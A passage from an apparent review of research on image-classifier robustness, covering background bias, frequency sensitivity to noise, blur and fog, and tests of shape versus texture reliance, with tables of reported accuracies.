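Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

This distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues computed it for ten ImageNet classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they then ranked the classes by their distance from the class of the scene's original object.

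Average accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew in all 35 models tested, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and a CLIP model. Accuracy was 9–19 points lower for the farthest 25 classes than for the nearest 25, with a mean drop of 14.5 points. Pasting artefacts affect both groups, so the comparison controls for them, as ImageNet-9 does.

The objects' size and position barely varied with distance, but some cut-outs were harder to recognise than others. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for size, position and the average difficulty of each scene and each cut-out, the mean decline was 9.9 points. Other differences between the near and far combinations therefore accounted for about a third of the original decline.

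The measure might also have produced some of the decline itself, because it was derived from classifiers. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points in the eight tested models that had contributed to the measure and by 13.3 points in models from unrelated families, so this overlap explains little of the decline. Bersch and colleagues also built a measure from three networks trained mainly without labels, adding a last layer trained on ImageNet labels. With this measure, the mean decline was 12.0 points.

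When Bersch and colleagues instead measured distance by the WordNet hierarchy of word meanings, or by CLIP's codes for the class names, mean accuracy fell and then rose again as distance increased. The steady decline thus depends on which classes vision models treat as similar, and nobody has tested whether that similarity matches what people find out of place.

A likely explanation is that a scene makes the network favour the class it usually contains and, to a lesser extent, similar classes. In support of this, six representative models tested on the empty scenes chose the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing one. Over all 35 models, wrong answers fell among the nearest classes 8.9 times as often as when Bersch and colleagues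 shuffled the labels between scenes.

In 76 of the 260 scenes, however, accuracy rose with distance or stayed level. These were more often human surroundings than natural ones. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but have not tested this.

### Evidence that does not reach the final answer

A classifier that outputs the wrong class may still have detected the object. Bersch and colleagues looked for such cases in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into 196 patches. An extra token, called the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the network uses it to classify the image. Applying the last layer to each patch separately shows which class scores highest for that patch.

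The network classified 57.2% of 75,000 composites correctly. In another 14.1%, its final answer was wrong although at least 20 patches favoured the correct class. These "found-but-lost" cases made up about a third of all errors. In 98.7% of them, the correct class was among the network's top five answers, typically in second place. In the last layer, the evidence in the patches continued to move towards the object's class while the CLS token moved away from it.

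Bersch and colleagues tested how many such errors they could reverse by swapping the network's first and second choices when the two scores were close, the patches favouring the second choice formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were far apart on the distance measure. The swap recovered 4,277 found-but-lost cases, corrected 428 other errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 points.

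This gain is an optimistic estimate because the thresholds were chosen on the same images. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. Found-but-lost cases also explain little of the decline in accuracy on more distant backgrounds, since most of the additional errors there were cases where fewer than 20 patches favoured the correct class.

### Small objects and objects in corners

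The effect of the background also depends on how much of the picture the object fills. ImageNet photographers usually put the object near the centre, and its bounding box covers about half the image on average. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, shrank the contents of each bounding box and pasted them onto a 224-by-224-pixel background, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the original, with the object removed by inpainting, or a random one.

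The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that got 76.1% of the normal images right.

| Size of pasted box | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 84 × 84 pixels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 56 × 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

With a centred box of 112 pixels, the network kept 71% of its accuracy when a random background replaced the object's own, but with a 56-pixel box it kept only 23%. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on the cue that covers more of the image. Shrinking the box also reduced accuracy on the object's own background, from 65.9% to 38.6%. A classifier can therefore lose many percentage points of accuracy on photographs of distant animals even if the animals are in their usual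 habitat.

Position mattered much less for this network. A second ResNet-50, trained with stronger data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), was more accurate on normal images, at 80.3%. But with an 84-pixel box on a random background, it got 33.3% right in the centre and only 20.0% in the corner, where it did worse than the plainer network.

The experiment has no control using backgrounds from the same class, and the pasted rectangles include some of the old background around the object. Some of the loss on random backgrounds may therefore come from visible seams and mismatched lighting. The visibility of these artefacts would also vary with size, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much of the loss the background causes.

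### CounterAnimal and the dispute over its gap

Natural photographs avoid pasting artefacts, but the experimenter can no longer hold the object constant across backgrounds. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife sightings, and labelled the background of each one. They ran a CLIP model on the photographs and, for each species, put those with the background on which it was most accurate in an "easy" group and those with the background on which it was least accurate in a "hard" group. They kept only species for which the model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds.

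The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. The table shows overall results for some of the models Wang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
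|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

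Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models learn spurious correlations from web data and that ImageNet-trained models are more robust to these correlations. All the CLIP models they tested had an accuracy gap, so the correlations are not peculiar to one network. The comparison with ImageNet-trained models is weaker evidence, because Wang and colleagues chose photographs with backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly, to reveal CLIP's weaknesses. If they had used an ImageNet-trained model to choose the photographs, the ranking might have been different.

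The accuracy gap may also reflect more than the background. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden. Choosing the background with the lowest accuracy also selects for any awkward pose, distance or lighting that goes with it. Even so, CounterAnimal is still used to test background bias, for instance in *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026).

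*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the background explanation by removing the backgrounds. It used a segmentation program to cut out each animal, put it on plain grey and enlarge it to fill the frame. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should have fallen to about zero. The same procedure raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%, so the method does work when the background is the main problem.

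Even the 6.5 points that disappeared may not all be due to the background, because enlarging each animal also reduced differences in size. Rubinstein and colleagues found that the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also takes the animal's outline as input. But AlphaCLIP still receives the background, so this result is weaker evidence that the background does not matter.

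Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used another method to estimate the share of errors caused by the background. They grouped similar patches of an image and blocked CLIP's access to one group at a time. They measured each group's importance by how much blocking it reduced the match between the image and the predicted class name. They attributed an error to the background if the important regions lay mostly outside the animal.

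A CLIP ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Across both groups, 60.4% of errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

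The background accounts for about a tenth of the gap according to these figures, while the masking experiment suggests up to four tenths. The estimates probably differ because confusion between similar animals can also depend on the background. A network may use the animal itself to narrow the choice to two spotted cats, then use the background to choose between them. Agarwal and colleagues would count a wrong choice as a fine-grained error as long as the important regions lay mainly on the cat. Their estimate of the background's share is therefore probably too low, and masking is the better guide because it removes the background. Either way, more than half of the gap seems to have other causes.

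To separate these causes, Agarwal and colleagues built a test called COVAR. They used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 kinds of surroundings, then altered the edited images in other ways, such as shrinking the object or changing the viewpoint. They later reported that human raters scored the editing an average of 4.86 out of 5 for how well it preserved the main object.

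On COVAR, changing only the background lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The average may include the effects of editing, because COVAR has no edited images with typical backgrounds for comparison.

Changes in size and viewpoint caused further large losses. A CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered web collection DataComp-1B correctly classified 62.2% of the images with new backgrounds. Shrinking the objects cut its accuracy to 32.6% and raised the share of its errors caused by the background from 15.7% to 30.2%. Changing the viewpoint cut accuracy to 30.3% but left that share almost unchanged, at 17.1%. So small objects made this model more dependent on the background, while unfamiliar viewpoints mostly made the object harder to recognise.

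## Noise, blur and fog: which frequencies a classifier uses

Noise, blur and fog alter every pixel in an image, including the object's, whereas replacing the background leaves the object's pixels unchanged. Researchers therefore can't identify the cue these corruptions remove by its location in the image. Instead, they describe each corruption by the scale of the detail it affects, which they measure with the Fourier transform.

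The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each made of smooth parallel stripes of light and dark. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of cycles, from light to dark and back, that it completes across the picture. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, because each needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. Every pattern also has a direction, a strength, and a phase, which determines where its light stripes lie.

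Low frequencies carry a picture's overall structure, and high frequencies carry local detail such as edges (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023, *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*). This division is approximate, because a sharp outline requires waves of many frequencies whose phases line up. In natural photographs, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones.

A low-pass filter removes the high-frequency patterns, which leaves a blurred picture or, if the filter is severe, a few blobs of colour. A high-pass filter keeps only the high frequencies, which leaves faint traces of edges and fine texture on an almost even grey.

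### Cues in blobs of colour and nearly blank pictures

Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs and tested them on photographs with the same filtering. With low-pass filtering, accuracy was still above 30%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, when the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour. With high-pass filtering, accuracy was about 50% on pictures that looked almost blank. Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to make the remaining detail visible.

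Both low and high frequencies therefore contain cues that predict the label. But these networks had only these cues to learn from, so the experiment does not show that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses them.

Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, split images in a different way to test an ordinary ResNet-50. They rebuilt each colour channel from its k strongest components, where a component is a vertical pattern multiplied by a horizontal one. The network's accuracy rose sharply as k went from 50 to 100, although components 51 to 100 added nothing meaningful that a person could see.

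In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (2022), Karantzas, Besier and colleagues trained a convolutional network on greyscale images from five ImageNet classes. For each test image, they found a small set of frequencies that kept the network's loss unchanged. Images containing only these frequencies looked like unrecognisable textures, yet the network classified them as well as before. Removing the same frequencies from the original images left the objects easy to recognise, but the network's performance fell by about 45%. This fall is probably much larger than an ordinary filter would cause, because the search fitted a separate set of frequencies to each image.

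### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the ImageNet validation images as a standard way to measure the effect of corruptions. It has 15 types of corruption in four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well classifiers handle alterations they were not trained on. It hardly measures this any more for web-scale models, because their training images already include many blurred and noisy photographs.

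They summarise the results as the mean corruption error, or mCE:

mCE(f) = 100 × (1/K) × Σₖ [ Σₛ Eₖₛ(f) / Σₛ Eₖₛ(f₀) ]

K is the number of corruption types, Eₖₛ(f) is the error rate of classifier f on corruption k at severity s, and f₀ is a baseline classifier. Dividing by the baseline's error adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption, since fog often hides the object more than a change in brightness does. A classifier with the same error rates as the baseline scores 100, and lower scores are better.

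Hendrycks and Dietterich scored classifiers on corrupted images relative to AlexNet, an early convolutional network whose score was set at 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, where lower is better, but its error rate on unaltered images was also much lower, at 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When they counted only the additional errors that the corruptions caused, the ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet. Their lower error rate on corrupted images therefore reflected the general progress in accuracy on ImageNet.

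An mCE is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline. Yin and colleagues used an ordinarily trained network as the baseline for CIFAR-10-C, so their scores are not comparable with those that use AlexNet as the baseline.

### What training on noise gains and loses

A simple defence against noise is to train on noisy images. Yin and colleagues added Gaussian noise, an independent random change to each pixel, to CIFAR-10 training images. For each training step, they picked a random noise strength, up to a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

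Yin and colleagues compared the resulting network with three others of the same design. One had ordinary training, and another had adversarial training, on images perturbed to make the network fail. The third used AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automatic search had selected for accuracy on unaltered images. They removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the test includes them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, for some of the 15 corruptions. The 15 did not include Gaussian noise.

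| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

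Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 24 points on shot noise, the grain that appears because light arrives in discrete particles, but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet, where noise training raised accuracy on shot noise from 43% to 68% and lowered it on fog from 57% to 47%.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) had already reported the trade-off in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They found that adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 86% to 55%. Their 86% is higher than Yin and colleagues' 82% average over all five severities, so the two papers probably used different networks or corrupted images.

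Adversarial training has a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in the table but a worse mCE. Because mCE averages ratios of errors, a few extra errors on an easy corruption can outweigh a large improvement on a hard one. On glass blur, adversarial training cut the error rate from 43% to 20%, a ratio of 0.46. On brightness, it raised the error rate from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.55. Across these two corruptions, average accuracy rose by about eight points, but the mCE would be 151.

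The ranking changes again when the networks are compared by relative accuracy, which is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on the unaltered originals. Adversarial training has the highest average relative accuracy at 93%, followed by AutoAugment and noise training at 89% and ordinary training at 80%. However, the adversarially trained network was only 87% accurate on unaltered images.

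The benefit of noise training also depends on how it is done. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues got larger gains on ImageNet-C than Ford and colleagues. They started from a trained ResNet-50, left half of each training batch free of noise, and tuned the noise strength. Done this way, noise training beat almost every earlier method for that network. This is compatible with the trade-off, since average accuracy can rise while accuracy on fog falls.

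### Which frequencies a network is sensitive to

Yin and colleagues suspected that noise training makes a network ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to the test images and measured the error rate:

perturbed image = X + r · v · Uᵢⱼ

X is the original image. Uᵢⱼ is the wave pattern whose vertical and horizontal frequencies are i and j, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. The number v sets the size of the change, and r is randomly +1 or −1. A Fourier heat map plots the error rate for every pair (i, j). Yin and colleagues set v to 4 for CIFAR-10. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so the typical change to a pixel is 4/√1,024, or an eighth of the range from black to white.

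The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks much more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. In a related test that limited noise to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

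The next step was to relate these sensitivities to the corruptions. If C(X) is the corrupted image, then C(X) − X is what the corruption changed, and the share of this change at high frequencies is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

H is a high-pass filter, and the squared double bars denote energy, the sum of squared pixel values. The filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so the high-frequency share of its energy is about 0.71. Fog and contrast changes have lower shares because most of their energy is at low frequencies. Across the 15 corruptions, noise training and adversarial training tended to help more when this share was larger.

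This pattern is only a correlation, and training on noise may change a network in other ways. So Yin and colleagues also trained networks with a filter on the input. A low-pass filter raised accuracy on glass blur from 57% to 88%, but lowered it on fog from 90% to 82% and on contrast from 82% to 69%. These results are better evidence for their explanation because the filter directly controls which frequencies the network receives.

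A high-pass filter reduced accuracy on every corruption of CIFAR-10, especially noise and blur. On ImageNet, however, it raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%. That filter removed less than 1% of the frequencies, including the picture's average brightness, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about one point. The ordinary ImageNet network therefore lost accuracy in fog partly because it used low-frequency information that added little to its accuracy on unaltered images.

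Data augmentation can shift a network towards low or high frequencies. Karantzas and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on images of varying scale shifted the network towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images shifted it towards high frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues measured sensitivity by calculating how strongly the loss responds to a small change at each frequency, without adding any patterns. The result depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A heat map therefore describes one trained network and is weak evidence about classifiers in general.

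### Noise that imitates fog

If training on high-frequency noise protects against high-frequency corruptions, training on low-frequency noise should protect against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this prediction with "fog noise". They gave each wave pattern an independent random strength, with a typical size equal to that of the same pattern in the fog corruption:

fog noise = Σᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ Uᵢⱼ, where zᵢⱼ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σᵢⱼ

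The σᵢⱼ values come from measurements of fog. Training on this noise made the network more robust to single low-frequency patterns, as expected, but much less accurate on fog itself.

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. In the filtering experiment, accuracy fell much faster as they removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones, which supports this explanation. They present it as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

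Another possible reason is that fog noise matches only the average strength of each frequency in fog. Real fog contains clouds, in which many waves line up, whereas the waves in fog noise are independent. A network could learn to handle independent waves and still fail on clouds. The five-point loss at the lowest severity also suggests that training on fog noise may have reduced the network's accuracy in general.

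Yin and colleagues conclude that the link between frequency and robustness is strongest for high-frequency corruptions and does not predict every result. They are more hopeful about varied augmentation such as AutoAugment, which improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation and reached 95% on both fog and contrast. But its heat map showed that it was less robust than ordinary training at some frequencies. They warn that researchers may tune augmentation to a particular list of corruptions, and doubt that augmentation alone can solve the problem.

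### Frequency shortcuts

The heat map does not separate the classes, but a network may use different frequencies to recognise zebras and ships. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for frequency shortcuts, in which a network recognises a class from a small, specific set of frequencies.

One experiment used artificial images in which one class contained only frequencies from a single band. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four versions of the data, even when the band was the highest one. Networks therefore start with whatever separates the classes most easily, which is not always the low frequencies. This agrees with the work on simplicity and availability.

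For photographs, Wang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time, measured how much the loss increased for each class, and kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most to that class. They filtered all the test images to leave only these frequencies. If the network still recognised the class but also assigned many images of other classes to it, they counted this as a frequency shortcut. The table shows some of the results.

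| Network | Class | Images of the class recognised | Other images assigned to the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 70% | 23% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | Container ship | 88% | 24% |
| ResNet-18 with altered textures | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |

Larger networks still learned these shortcuts, and augmentation often changed which classes had them. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, reduced recognition of filtered zebras from 80% to 16% but strengthened the shortcut for container ships. Training on images with altered textures almost removed the zebra shortcut but created a strong one for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape.

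The zebra result is less clear than it looks. The network has to assign even an unrecognisable picture to one of ten classes, so guessing would label 10% of the other images "zebra", and the observed 12% is barely higher. The experiment does show that 5% of the frequencies are enough for this network to recognise most zebras.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether such shortcuts affect out-of-distribution accuracy. They collected 700 drawings, sculptures, toys and other depictions of related classes, such as fishing vessels in place of container ships. Fishing vessels share some of the container ships' texture, and five of the six networks scored higher on them than their own average. Wang and colleagues warn that a new test can give a false impression of robustness if the shortcut still works on it.

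Their other main example is weak. They tested the networks on horses in place of zebras and counted "zebra" as the correct answer, which the networks gave for at most 6% of the horses. They take this as evidence that the networks relied on stripes. But a horse is not a zebra, so the test has no well-defined correct label. Stripes are also part of what makes an animal a zebra, so their correlation with the label is not spurious. A network that uses only stripes will still fail when blur removes them.

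### When low frequencies are the shortcut

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that low-frequency cues are the fragile ones in images where texture matters more than outline, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split the images with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, and trained networks from scratch with different frequencies missing. Work on everyday photographs can give the opposite impression, that high-frequency cues are the fragile ones.

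The networks relied mainly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which in these images carry shading and camera effects. Removing those frequencies from both training and test images raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the tissue images, for example, improved from 84% to 88%. So even without a distribution shift, the low-frequency cues were worse than the ones the networks had made little use of.

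Even the lowest severity of fog reduced these networks' accuracy by up to 70%. Removing the low frequencies in training and testing recovered up to 40%. Removing them also improved accuracy by up to 8% on photographs of everyday objects in new surroundings. Gaussian blur did little harm to the original networks, because they hardly used the detail that blur removes.

Şirin and colleagues removed low frequencies altogether, while Yin and colleagues added random low-frequency noise. This difference may explain why only the first method helped with fog. Without low frequencies, a network has to learn finer cues. When noise is added instead, the network still receives the low frequencies and has to separate the useful part from the noise.

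The results for large pretrained models are harder to interpret. Şirin and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of each model to recognise types of ground. Removing low frequencies improved the accuracy of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, by up to 1.5%. The accuracy of its larger successor, DINOv3, stayed level at first, but CLIP's fell sharply. Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. However, part of CLIP's fall may come from the unfamiliar input, because its pretraining had not included such filtered images, whereas the smaller networks had trained on them from the start.

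A network's frequency profile may also be a by-product of what makes it robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks that were made more robust to adversarial perturbations by training them to match recordings of human brain activity. Across these networks and their controls, robustness correlated at 0.98 with reliance on frequencies from 28 to 56 cycles per image.

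Shao and colleagues then trained other networks to use this band by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in some of the training images. The networks relied more on the band, as intended, but became less robust. Steering networks towards low frequencies made them only modestly more robust, although it changed their frequency profiles far more than the brain recordings had. One explanation Shao and colleagues offer is that this training teaches a network which frequencies to use but not which patterns within them. Their experiments concern adversarial perturbations, so they do not refute Yin and colleagues' account of noise and fog, but they are a reason for caution about any argument from a heat map alone.

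### Fragile cues and destroyed information

A corruption can break the cue a network relies on but leave other usable cues intact, or it can destroy so much of the image that no classifier could identify the label. To tell these cases apart, one can train another classifier on the corrupted images. If it can classify them accurately, they still contain enough information to identify the label.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues allows this comparison for CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption, they trained a network on all the other corruptions at the same severity and tested it on the one left out. The ordinary network was 96.3% accurate on unaltered images, and the table's last column gives the share of its drop from that accuracy that this training recovered.

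| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on all other corruptions | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 93.4% | 90% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 93.7% | 89% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 90.2% | 85% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 85.0% | 72% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 90.2% | 56% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 88.1% | 49% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 90.6% | 10% |

Most of the loss on noise, pixelation and glass blur was therefore avoidable. Some of the training corruptions closely resembled the one left out, as speckle noise resembles shot noise, so the figures overstate how well a network would handle a wholly new corruption. But any success still shows that the label was recoverable from the image.

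AutoAugment recovered 74% of the accuracy the ordinary network lost on fog and 93% of what it lost on contrast. On average over the five severities, destroyed information can therefore explain only a small part of these losses, and the unrecovered share does not measure how much information was destroyed.

Broken correlations do not necessarily explain the rest of the loss. A cue may survive in a noisy picture, but the noise may also activate the filters that detect it, so the network's later layers receive unfamiliar values. Retraining would fix this too. The comparison separates avoidable losses from unavoidable ones, but identifying the broken cue takes a more specific test.

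A barely visible change to noisy images can cause an avoidable loss of accuracy. Ford and colleagues took an ImageNet network that had been trained on Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It classified 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used the published files, which are lightly compressed JPEGs. The network had probably adapted to the exact statistics of uncompressed noise, which the compression changed.

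Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring how much information noise destroys. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15 and tested it on new images with the same kind of noise. It scored 77.5%, while an ordinary network scored 95% on clean images. Training and test images came from the same distribution, so a distribution shift cannot explain the 17.5-point difference. But the network classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, which suggests it had memorised many of them. It might have done better with more training images, so the lost information may account for less than 17.5 points.

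Lost information affects accuracy most at the highest severities. Zaigrajew and colleagues excluded severity 5 of ImageNet-C when they tested methods for steering image models, because corruption at that level often hides the object. An average over all five severities can therefore include images that no classifier could do well on.

The effect of corruptions that remove fine detail also depends on what they do to edges. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares an ordinary classifier with one trained to rely more on edges. The edge-based classifier kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one under JPEG compression, even at high severities, where fine texture disappears but the main edges remain. It kept less under strong pixelation, which breaks outlines into blocks.

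## Shuffled patches and swapped textures

Blur and noise damage an object's outline, texture and smaller parts together. To find out which of these cues a classifier uses, researchers scramble images to destroy one cue while leaving the others as intact as they can. If accuracy stays high, the classifier did not need that cue for those images. It may still have used the cue, because a network that can recognise a zebra by either its stripes or its legs will pass a test that removes only one of them. If accuracy falls sharply, either the classifier needed the cue or the alteration added something that disrupted its predictions, such as hard edges between misplaced squares. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether ImageNet classifiers rely on texture or shape, largely because these explanations are hard to separate.

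### What each alteration removes

Patch shuffling is the simplest method. In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) cut each image into a k × k grid of squares and put them back in random order. In an image 224 pixels wide, the squares are about 75 pixels wide for k = 3 and 37 for k = 6. Shuffling preserves colour, texture and any part of the object that fits inside one square, but destroys the arrangement of the squares and any part that a cut runs through. Patch rotation turns each square in place, which keeps the rough layout but breaks contours where squares meet.

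Texture synthesis removes the layout without leaving seams. Let Fᵢ(p) be the response of a network's filter i at position p in the image. The Gram matrix measures how strongly each pair of filters responds at the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

The Gram matrix is summed over all positions, so it contains no information about where in the picture a pattern was. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices match those of a photograph. The resulting image has the photograph's textures and small fragments of its objects, in new places.

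Style transfer combines two pictures by generating an image that matches the Gram matrices of one and the position-by-position filter responses of the other. The result can be a cat's outline covered in elephant skin.

Researchers smooth images to weaken texture while keeping shape. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so it flattens fur or bark but keeps strong edges. Gaussian blur ignores colour differences, so it softens the edges too.

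### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts at all. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s modified so that each unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every class for each patch separately and averages the scores over all N patches:

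score for class c = (1/N) Σₚ (score for class c from patch p)

Rearranging the patches would not change this average. Such models, called bag-of-features models, were the most successful approach to large-scale object recognition before deep learning.

With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. With 33-pixel patches, the BagNet reached 87.6%, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the most useful patches contained eyes, legs or beaks. For the tench, a large fish, the network often used fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

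Small patches are enough to label most ImageNet pictures, but ordinary networks might still use larger structures. Brendel and Bethge tested this with texture synthesis. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% on the original images to 79.4% on synthesised versions, which people found much harder to recognise. The test favours VGG-16 because the synthesis preserves the statistics of the network's own filter responses. The method does not work for ResNets, for reasons that were unclear in 2019.

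Another test replaced squares of an image with their average colour, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of replacing distant squares together equals the sum of their separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks such as ResNet-50 combined distant parts in more complicated ways. So by 2019 there was evidence that the bag-of-features account fitted VGG-16 better than ResNet-50.

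### Cat shapes with elephant skin

The best-known evidence for a reliance on texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. All four networks in the study recognised every one of these pictures. Style transfer then combined them into 1,280 images, most of which had the shape of one category and the texture of another. The standard measure for such cue-conflict images is

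shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

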